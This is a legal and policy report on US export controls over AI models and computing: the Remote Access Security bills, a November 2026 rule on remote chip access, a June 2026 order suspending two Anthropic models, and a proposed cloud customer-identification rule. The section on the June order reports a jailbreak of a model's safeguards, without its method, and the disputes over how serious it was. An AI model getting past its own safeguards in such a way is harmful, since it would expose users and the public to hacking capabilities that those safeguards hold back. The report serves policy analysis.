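The House bill could cover model APIs. A closed model is software or technology, so it counts as an item even though the control list doesn't mention it. API customers access it over the internet. One could object that "access" should mean direct use of the item, as when someone who rents a chip loads a program onto it. But the bill's supporters had more than chips in mind. Huizenga spoke of restricting China's access to "our most advanced AI technologies", and Representative Michael Baumgartner cited access to hacking tools as an example.

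The bill would let Commerce write rules once the Secretary determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to get a licence. Baumgartner told the House that the bill covered only people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but the text contains no such limit. A court would normally give more weight to the text than to a speech, so Commerce could probably use the bill against a customer in Canada or Portugal.

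The Senate bill almost certainly wouldn't reach a model API. It borrows NIST's definition of infrastructure as a service, which requires that customers be able to run their own software, and an API that only lets them send prompts to somebody else's model doesn't meet it. The customer would have to be using rented infrastructure even for the bill's examples of dangerous uses, including one that sounds like using a hacking model through an API: "accessing capabilities primarily designed for offensive cyberspace operations". Model weights also fall outside the Senate bill now that BIS has removed them from the control list.

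The narrower text has other advantages. Cloud companies would know which countries to look for, and Commerce would have to report within a year on how to protect privacy and keep compliance costs down. The House version could be applied more easily to new kinds of service, but it would give the executive branch power over nearly any software that foreigners use online.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

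On 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS released an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement that suggests disagreement inside the government.

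The rule responds to a trade that export controls had encouraged. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as a result.

The new section 744.24 of the regulations restricts access to computing power by controlling chip exports, because computing time, unlike a chip, is not an item. Exporters need a licence for an advanced chip if they know it is going to a data centre abroad that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

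BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice the number of trillions of multiply-and-add operations it can do per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion such operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. The rule sets a limit of 12,000,000 for all the chips together, which a data centre exceeds by providing 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. Chips at different sites count together if the sites work as a single pool.

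A data centre can also break the rule after the chips have arrived. If it starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to operators that had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

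BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already made customer checks a condition of some chip sales to China. The November rule extends the idea to data centres worldwide, but it doesn't specify which documents a customer has to show.

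The rule controls the movement of chips rather than customers' use of them. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips installed in data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, while renting them in Malaysia would require a licence. Other rules, such as blacklists of particular companies, may still apply.

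### Whether the rule reaches model APIs

The rule covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this includes renting chips to an unrestricted customer that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI means super intelligence, and D:5 is the list of countries under an arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) likewise says the rule covers customers that provide models for companies in restricted countries.

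Suppose an American model provider rents chips in a Japanese data centre and sells API access to a Chinese-owned company. If "providing" a model includes running it to answer the company's requests, the chips are being used partly for a restricted company, and the exporter who supplies them may need a licence. If "providing" means delivering a trained model for the company to keep, API access doesn't count. The wording fits both readings, and it comes from the rule's preamble, which helps to interpret the regulation but isn't part of it.

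The answer also depends on how BIS counts computing power. If it counts only the computing used to answer the Chinese-owned company's requests, few API customers would use as much as 758 H100s provide. If it counts all the chips running the model, because any of them might answer the next request, a single Chinese-owned customer could put a large data centre over the limit. Either way, a provider would need to know which of its customers have parents in restricted countries, since its data centre operator will have to answer the exporter's questions.

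The one exemption covers systems that only rank, filter or suggest content or products, such as an online shop's recommendation system. It excludes systems that generate new content, so a language model can't qualify.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS previously held that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. WilmerHale argue that, if the new rule requires a licence for the service itself, it makes a large exception to that position without a change in the statute. They add that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed a new law. BIS can reply that it has long controlled what people do with exported items, and that letting a Chinese company run programs on an American chip is a use of the chip. That argument seems strong for a data centre that holds exported chips. It gets weaker as more intermediaries separate the user from the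 chips, and it is quite strained for an API customer who has never heard of the data centre.

Since October 2023, BIS rules have restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, wherever the chips go. BIS now says this always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power, and it tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* is scornful of this claim, with some reason. The May 2025 policy statement treated training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use, which is an odd way to describe something already forbidden in many cases. The two positions can be reconciled, since the older rule applies only when the Chinese company is the main user, but many companies will say they had no fair warning.

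Congress could settle the matter in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating revised versions of several chip bills for inclusion. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions, but there was no final text. A ban on remote access to chips would give the November rule a stronger legal basis but would not clearly extend it to model APIs. If the two Remote Access Security Acts don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

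### Four cases

An engineer at a bank in Toronto calls a model API that runs on servers in Virginia. Under the advisory opinions, this isn't an export, because neither the model nor the chips move. The November rule doesn't apply either, since the chips are in the United States and Canada isn't a restricted country. The Senate bill wouldn't apply for the same reason, and because she isn't renting infrastructure. Under the House bill, Commerce could require a licence, because she is a foreign person using an item over the internet. BIS can also notify a named company, through an is-informed letter, that specified exports now need a licence. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic affected foreign users like her.

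The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm is in a different position, because the November rule and the Senate bill both depend on where its ultimate parent is. Suppose it rents 700 of the 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. Those 700 chips have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million, just under the limit. If it rents 100 more, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the arrangement needs a licence. A cautious operator would add up the TPP rented by all its restricted customers, since lawyers mostly describe the limit as applying to companies in the plural.

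If a smaller data centre has 500 H100s and the subsidiary uses 300 of them, the total is well under 12 million. But on BIS's reading the 2023 rule applies, because the subsidiary uses 60% of the computing power. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the shipment.

If the subsidiary rents its chips in Virginia, section 744.24 doesn't cover the rental, but either bill would allow Commerce to regulate it. If the subsidiary buys only API access, the result depends on where the model runs. Requests that go to American servers are outside the November rule, but requests that go to a data centre in Japan might fall within it. A provider that spreads its traffic around the world to avoid congestion may have to start routing some customers' requests according to who owns those customers.

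A third case involves an Indian citizen who works in Seattle for an AI developer on a temporary visa. When she uses the company's model through its API, she receives no technology or source code from inside the model, so there is no deemed export. If the company gives her controlled source code or design documents, that is a deemed export to India, and the company needs a licence if the control list requires one for India. Giving her the weights is harder to classify. The AI Diffusion Rule placed weights in the technology category, where deemed exports are possible, but that entry no longer exists. The classification has little practical effect for now, because nothing on the control list singles out weights.

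The Senate bill covers only users outside the United States. The House bill covers a foreign person who connects from anywhere other than where the item is, so it would cover a foreign national in Seattle who uses a server in Virginia, but not a permanent resident doing the same. If Commerce chose to use the power that way, an employer would need to know its staff's immigration status before giving them access to a model.

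Downloading weights is the simplest case in principle, because a file leaves the country. A developer that sends a closed model's weights from Virginia to a company in Toronto is exporting an item. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, that export would have needed a licence or an exception if the model was large enough. Since 19 November 2026, no entry on the control list has specifically covered those weights, so the developer can generally send them to Canada without a licence. It would still need one to send them to an embargoed country such as Iran, and it couldn't knowingly supply them to a weapons programme.

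The export regulations don't cover software and technology that anyone can get without restriction, so they don't apply to open weights. A Chinese company can download the weights and run them on its own computers. If it rents more than 758 H100s in Malaysia to run them, the data centre needs a licence for the chips but not for the weights.

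## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department demanded export licences for access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. It did so even though, according to advisory opinions from its own Bureau of Industry and Security, a customer who uses software on a remote server doesn't receive an export of it. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to *License to model* (2026), an account of the episode by the law firm HSF Kramer.

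### From voluntary review to licence requirement

On 2 June the White House issued Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order lets developers show the government certain advanced models before release for a review of up to 30 days, mainly of their hacking capabilities. It expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit. Agencies still had to decide which models it would cover, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gave August as the deadline for a formal process.

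Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. The company offered Fable 5, the heavily safeguarded version, to the general public. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before the launch, according to the think tank CEPA.

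At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, so it took effect at once and BIS didn't have to publish a rule. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night and left its other models running.

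After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access this way. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

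On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Baran (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce can reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Customers regained access on 1 July.

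### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic couldn't identify foreign persons, as export law defines them, from its ordinary account data. A payment card and a network address in Ohio could belong to a citizen, a permanent resident or an engineer on a temporary visa. A passport check alone wouldn't have solved this, because permanent residents carry foreign passports but don't count as foreign persons. If a company's employees shared an account, Anthropic would have needed to know each employee's status.

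Anthropic says it suspended both models for all users because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." The company is an interested party, but its explanation is credible. It had a strong commercial reason to keep serving the Americans it was still allowed to serve, and it couldn't have verified the nationality of a mass-market product's users in 90 minutes.

The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem because Commerce approved whole organisations and let all their employees use Mythos 5, including foreign ones. An approved American bank, for example, didn't have to separate its Canadian analysts from its American ones. For these customers, the government assessed the organisation instead of checking each person's nationality, which is much closer to how a bank assesses a business customer.

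### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's first letter didn't explain the danger. The public account of the government's reasons comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whom *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes at length. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and imposed the control only after the company refused.

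The partner was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown, so a frivolous complaint seems unlikely, but we can't tell from its involvement how serious the flaw was.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak from the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities it exposed were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic says every model it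 tested could reproduce.

If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and the security case for the order is weak. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is striking because Commerce had found the safeguards inadequate, but we have only Anthropic's account of it. Even if that account is accurate, it doesn't confirm that weaker models could do the same things.

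Even given that comparison, the government had reason to worry that a narrow way past Fable 5's safeguards might be followed by a broader one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only safeguards separate the public from what Anthropic itself calls the best hacking capabilities of any model. Anthropic acknowledged that broader methods would probably appear eventually, and relied on making them hard to find and on monitoring use closely enough to catch them. This worry explains the action against Fable 5 better than the action against Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted partners and which had fewer safeguards to get past.

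The remedy fits Anthropic's account better than Sacks'. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. That makes sense if the original behaviour was harmless, but it would be an odd response to a cyber weapon.

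Some observers suspected a political motive. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But OpenAI soon faced pressure too. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The administration's conduct therefore looks at least partly like a general change in policy, though it treated Anthropic more harshly.

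### Emerging technology: section 4817(b)(1)

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model with unusual hacking ability could plausibly qualify, and the word "interim" suggests that Congress wanted Commerce to be able to act before a full rule was ready.

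To cover API access, Commerce also has to show that a customer who uses the model receives some technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might equate access with release because a foreign laboratory can copy part of a model's ability through distillation. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers, such as instructions that help someone build controlled hacking software, might themselves count as technology under the export regulations. Sending such an answer abroad would then be an export in the ordinary sense, even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

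This theory, however, covers only the dangerous answers. A foreign user who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract receives no controlled technology. To justify blocking that user too, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The letter doesn't fit the theory well either, because it named the models but, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, didn't identify any controlled item that they were needed to develop or use.

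The deemed-export rule's treatment of computer code weakens the distillation argument. The rule leaves out compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to the source code. If sharing a compiled program doesn't count as releasing its source code, it's hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count as releasing its weights just because someone could use them for distillation. BIS also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

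Procedure is another obstacle. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process that, in the members' reading, section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and, if not, on what basis it could skip it. A full public process for these two models seems very unlikely, since the letter came only ten days after the executive order and three days after the launch.

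The legal case for the order is strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some may work directly with the model weights, which Rozenshtein regards as the clearest fit for export law. A control on access to the weights could have kept out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, but it would not have affected ordinary customers, whatever their nationality.

### Military intelligence: section 744.22(b)

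The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The provision applies to any item subject to the regulations, so Commerce doesn't need to put the model on the control list first.

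Commerce can argue that API access falls within the purpose of this rule. A Chinese intelligence officer who wants to break into a foreign network may not care whether the model's weights are in Virginia or Beijing, as long as the model can help him. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. Commerce could also defend the worldwide scope, since the same officer could open an account in Portugal under a false name.

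But section 744.22(b) still applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers of an item. The rule is about diversion, in which an item reaches someone who shouldn't have it. API customers never have the model, so they can't pass it on. They can pass on answers or let someone else use their account, which may be just as dangerous, but BIS's advisory opinions treat the underlying use as a service. The House evidently thought the law had a gap here when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

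The worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with the regulation's text. A rule written for a short list of countries became the basis for a licence requirement covering ordinary users in countries such as Canada and Portugal. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. Someone could have opened a false account in Portugal before June 2026 too, and if that possibility is enough to justify the requirement, the regulation's list of countries hardly limits anything.

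Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations exempt widely distributed software, which Harvard Law Review considers plausible. This argument is more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which few people could use. But even Fable 5 customers could only send prompts to the model, not copy it.

The Treasury's sanctions power wouldn't have been an easy substitute. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Treasury has a better precedent for regulating remote use. But the statute behind those sanctions forbids restricting "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers.

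On balance, Commerce had reasonable authority to apply the letter to foreign staff who handled the weights, but its authority to apply it to customers was doubtful. Its best argument for covering customers, that the models could give dangerous answers, would have supported a narrower order than the one it issued.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, took these questions to court in Washington on 23 June by suing the government. When Fable 5 went offline, the company had developers in Canada and was building the model into products that draft documents and manage cases.

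Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Its complaint also cited the protection for informational materials. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that the company asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. Anthropic wasn't a party to the suit and didn't bring its own. It thanked the administration for working with it.

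Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls, as Legion's lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). So no court decided whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce can make the same claim again. A company that loses a model for a few weeks may never get a judgment, because the government can end the case by restoring access.

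### Nationality checks, continuity and foreign reliance

If Anthropic had already had a working check of its customers' nationality in June, citizens and permanent residents could have kept using the models. Legion's Canadian developers and every customer abroad would still have lost access. The check would have limited the damage from the order, but the jailbreak worked regardless of who typed it, and there's no evidence that checking nationality would have made anyone safer from hackers.

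The government also did not insist on such a check before lifting the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed about access by foreign nationals. The company did amend its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which leaves it better prepared for a similar order. Law firms such as Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told other companies to consider whether they need similar controls.

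The case is better evidence about continuity of service. An American official can remove a widely used model in one evening, and a contract doesn't protect the customer. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, but it couldn't rely on that right while Anthropic faced criminal penalties for honouring it. Spare capacity and backup generators don't help with this kind of outage either.

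We can't learn from this episode how much damage losing an essential model would do, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. Nobody had built years of operations around it, and customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. In its complaint, Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. But Legion was describing losing ground to competitors, and the court never tested the claim. An order against the older models that hospitals and banks had already tested and installed would probably have done far more damage.

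Foreign governments and companies asked whether they could rely on American models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the United States had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe or any other ally. The events mostly support him, because American customers lost access when European ones did, and the government's stated concern was a security flaw.

The way access returned is less reassuring. For four days the approved users of Mythos 5 were American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about its international Glasswing partners. These partners were using the model to defend computer systems, so they presumably needed it about as much as the Americans did. A foreign hospital or bank has reason to plan for a similar delay if it expects American officials to attend to American organisations first in an emergency, even if it doesn't think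 Washington is hostile. HSF Kramer accordingly advises companies to review their contracts and prepare for the sudden loss of a model they depend on.

### Proposals for a more orderly power

Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that the testing found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the risks he wanted tested: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

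Anthropic has also drafted a bill under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at Commerce's request. Its main advantage is that someone outside the department would see the evidence before customers lost access. In June, a judge could have asked whether weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and what CAISI thought of the safeguards. Legion's case shows that a court that becomes involved only after a shutdown may not rule before the shutdown ends. The drawback is delay in a real emergency. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but they would need help with the technical evidence, some of it classified, and they might defer to the government whenever it mentioned national security.

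Any such process needs a standard for deciding how bad a flaw is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a scale that would score jailbreaks on four points:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

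The June jailbreak would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were sound. Sacks would presumably have scored it much higher, so the scale would be of limited use unless someone independent applied it. The companies drafting the scale all sell access to frontier models.

BIS could instead publish a general control. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS hasn't yet classified permanently. BIS would set technical thresholds so that every developer could see whether its models crossed them. This would answer the House members' complaint that nobody could tell which other models might be next. It would not by itself settle whether API access is an export.

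A published threshold or a hearing before a judge would constrain formal orders, but might not have helped customers waiting for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had limited that release at the government's request, so there was no order for a court to review. A law meant to regulate this power would also have to cover requests that a company doesn't feel free to refuse, perhaps by requiring the government to put them in writing and publish them.

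## The customer identification rule proposed for cloud providers

When the June 2026 order arrived, Anthropic had no way to separate its foreign customers from its American ones. The Commerce Department had already drafted a rule that would require companies to do this, but only if they rented out computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It never took effect, but it is probably the US government's most detailed attempt at a customer check for any part of the AI industry.

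### Two executive orders

The rule addressed two concerns. The first was foreign hackers, the subject of President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021. These hackers rent American servers, use them to break into networks, and move to other rented servers before investigators can get the records. If they rent through a reseller abroad, there may be no records. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

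President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, added the concern that a foreign customer might rent enough chips to train an AI model that could automate cyberattacks. It directed the Commerce Department to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers and to make cloud companies report when foreign customers train such models.

Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The rule therefore focuses on foreign customers and would hardly affect an American hacker's account.

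### Which companies and which customers

The duties apply to American companies that offer infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including American resellers. A service is covered if the customer can use the rented computing resources to run software "that is not predefined", even on a free trial. There is no minimum size, so one small virtual server is enough to trigger the checks. The definition excludes foreign subsidiaries of American companies, although a subsidiary that resells its parent's service might still be covered as a foreign reseller.

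The rule counts anyone located in the United States as a "U.S. person", along with citizens, permanent residents and American companies. An Indian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa is therefore a U.S. person under the rule but a foreign person under the export regulations. A cloud company could identify its foreign customers more easily than Anthropic could in June 2026, because it wouldn't need to know the immigration status of customers in the country. For the same reason, a system built for this rule wouldn't have been enough to comply with the June order.

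For every customer, including Americans, the proposed rule would require cloud providers to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. Providers couldn't simply take the customer's word for it. If the customer and all its owners are US persons, the rest of the rule wouldn't apply to the account, but a single foreign beneficial owner would be enough to make it apply.

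The proposed rule is inconsistent about what data Americans must provide. According to the preamble, companies must collect the full set of data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones, but the regulatory text requires the full set only from foreign customers and foreign owners.

### A start-up rents 64 chips

Suppose a start-up in Nairobi rents 64 H100 chips for a month to adapt an open-weight model to medical questions in Swahili. It rents them from a reseller in Singapore, which rents them from an American cloud company. Under the proposed rule, the reseller would need a written customer identification program (CIP) that meets the same standards as the American company's own.

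First the reseller works out who owns the start-up. One founder has 45% of the shares, the other has 30%, and an investment fund has 25%. A beneficial owner is a person who holds at least 25% or has substantial control, the same test that banks use, so both founders qualify. The fund isn't a person, so the reseller has to find out whether somebody controls its stake. A hired chief executive with no shares could also qualify through control, but an investor with 24% and no influence wouldn't. Commerce hadn't settled on a definition of "substantial control" and asked the public what it should be.

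The reseller must then collect:

- names, including any the business trades under
- the main business address, the country of incorporation and the places where the start-up will use the chips
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access

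The rule would require providers to collect all this before opening the account, but the last item is a log that grows for as long as the customer stays. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it considered verifying them unnecessary and too burdensome.

The reseller then verifies the customer's identity using documents, such as an extract from the Kenyan company register, or other methods, such as comparing the start-up's details with a commercial database. It needs a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. For cases where it can't form that belief, its program must also specify when to refuse the customer, when to allow restricted use while checks continue, when to close the account, and how a genuine customer can get a mistake corrected.

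The reseller rechecks the information from time to time, and the start-up must report new beneficial owners. Under the rule, records stay on file for at least two years after the account closes or is last used.

So far, the provider has not had to ask what the start-up wants the chips for. Its identification program has to be "risk-based", but this mostly refers to the risk of misidentifying a customer, so a competent criminal with a real company and genuine documents could pass.

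### What the American company owes Commerce

The cloud company has to make sure its resellers run these programs. If Commerce asks for a reseller's written program, the company has ten days to supply it. If the company gets evidence that a reseller isn't carrying out its program, or isn't trying in good faith to stop attacks, it must take steps to close the reseller's account. It must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows the reseller hasn't fixed the problem.

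A Nairobi start-up that rents chips through a reseller could lose access to them halfway through a training run because of a problem with the reseller's paperwork. The proposed rule provides for redress when a customer fails an identity check, but not when the customer's reseller fails.

The proposed rule also has a gap further down the chain of resellers. The preamble describes a foreign reseller as one that has an account with an American provider. If the Singapore company sold to a second reseller in Nairobi, and the start-up bought from the second, it isn't clear that anyone would have to verify the start-up.

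Under the proposed rule, a cloud company would have to certify its own customer identification program and those of its foreign resellers every year. It would describe how it verifies customers and detects attacks, list its foreign resellers, and report how many foreign accounts remain unverified, how it will handle them, and when it will close them. A new company would have to certify before supplying its first foreign customer. A deliberate violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million or, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

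These certifications don't give Commerce the start-up's name if it passes its checks. They mainly ensure that a record exists when an investigator looks for one. The record is useful after an attack and might deter people who worry about being traced, but it does little to stop an attack already under way.

### The exemption for abuse prevention

A company can be exempted from the identity checks if Commerce approves its Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. Under the program, the company must identify warning signs of malicious activity, look for them, and respond by contacting the customer, closing the account or calling the police. Senior management must approve and oversee the program.

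Commerce would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before granting the exemption, and could revoke it at any time. It would also consider whether the company shares threat data with others in the industry and voluntarily helps investigators, so a company that wants the exemption may feel pressure to help.

If the cloud company and its Singapore reseller both received exemptions, the start-up might never have to name its owners. The companies would look for suspicious activity instead, so the rule treats monitoring an account as a possible substitute for knowing who owns it.

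### Special measures

Commerce could also order companies to refuse certain customers or impose conditions on them. It could act against a foreign person with a pattern of using American IaaS for attacks or reselling it to attackers, or against a whole country where a significant number of people do either. One factor in that decision is whether the country has a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence.

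If Commerce imposed such a measure on Singapore, the reseller could lose its account and the start-up would lose access to its chips, although Kenya was not involved. Before acting, Commerce would have to weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American competitiveness. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. The draft is also inconsistent about timing. Under the preamble, a determination takes effect after 30 days, but the regulation gives companies at least 180 days to comply.

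### Reports on training

The final duty is to report foreign customers who rent computing power to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A cloud company has 15 days to report once it knows, or has good reason to believe, that this is happening. A reseller reports to the cloud company, which passes the report on. Even companies with an approved abuse program must report these customers.

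The report names the customer and its ultimate owner. It gives the estimated number of calculations in the training run and the run's expected start and end dates, and describes how the customer protects the finished model's weights. It must also list any security failures at the customer in the past four years that exposed weights or source code. But the rule doesn't require the customer to get permission to train the model.

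Commerce planned to define the covered models later. Until then, Executive Order 14110 provisionally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations on a very large cluster at a single site. If each H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, the start-up's 64 chips do about 6.6 × 10²² in 30 days. That is roughly 1/1,500 of the threshold, so nobody would have to report the Swahili model.

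### What is left of the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, and Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since.

| Proposed duty | Executive order behind it | Position after the revocation |
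|---|---|---|
| American providers and resellers verify foreign customers | 13984 | Basis remains, no final rule |
| Exemptions for American providers | 13984 | Basis remains, no final rule |
| Special measures | 13984 | Basis remains, no final rule |
| Foreign resellers verify their customers | 14110 | Specific mandate gone |
| Reports on foreign training of large models | 14110 | Specific mandate gone |

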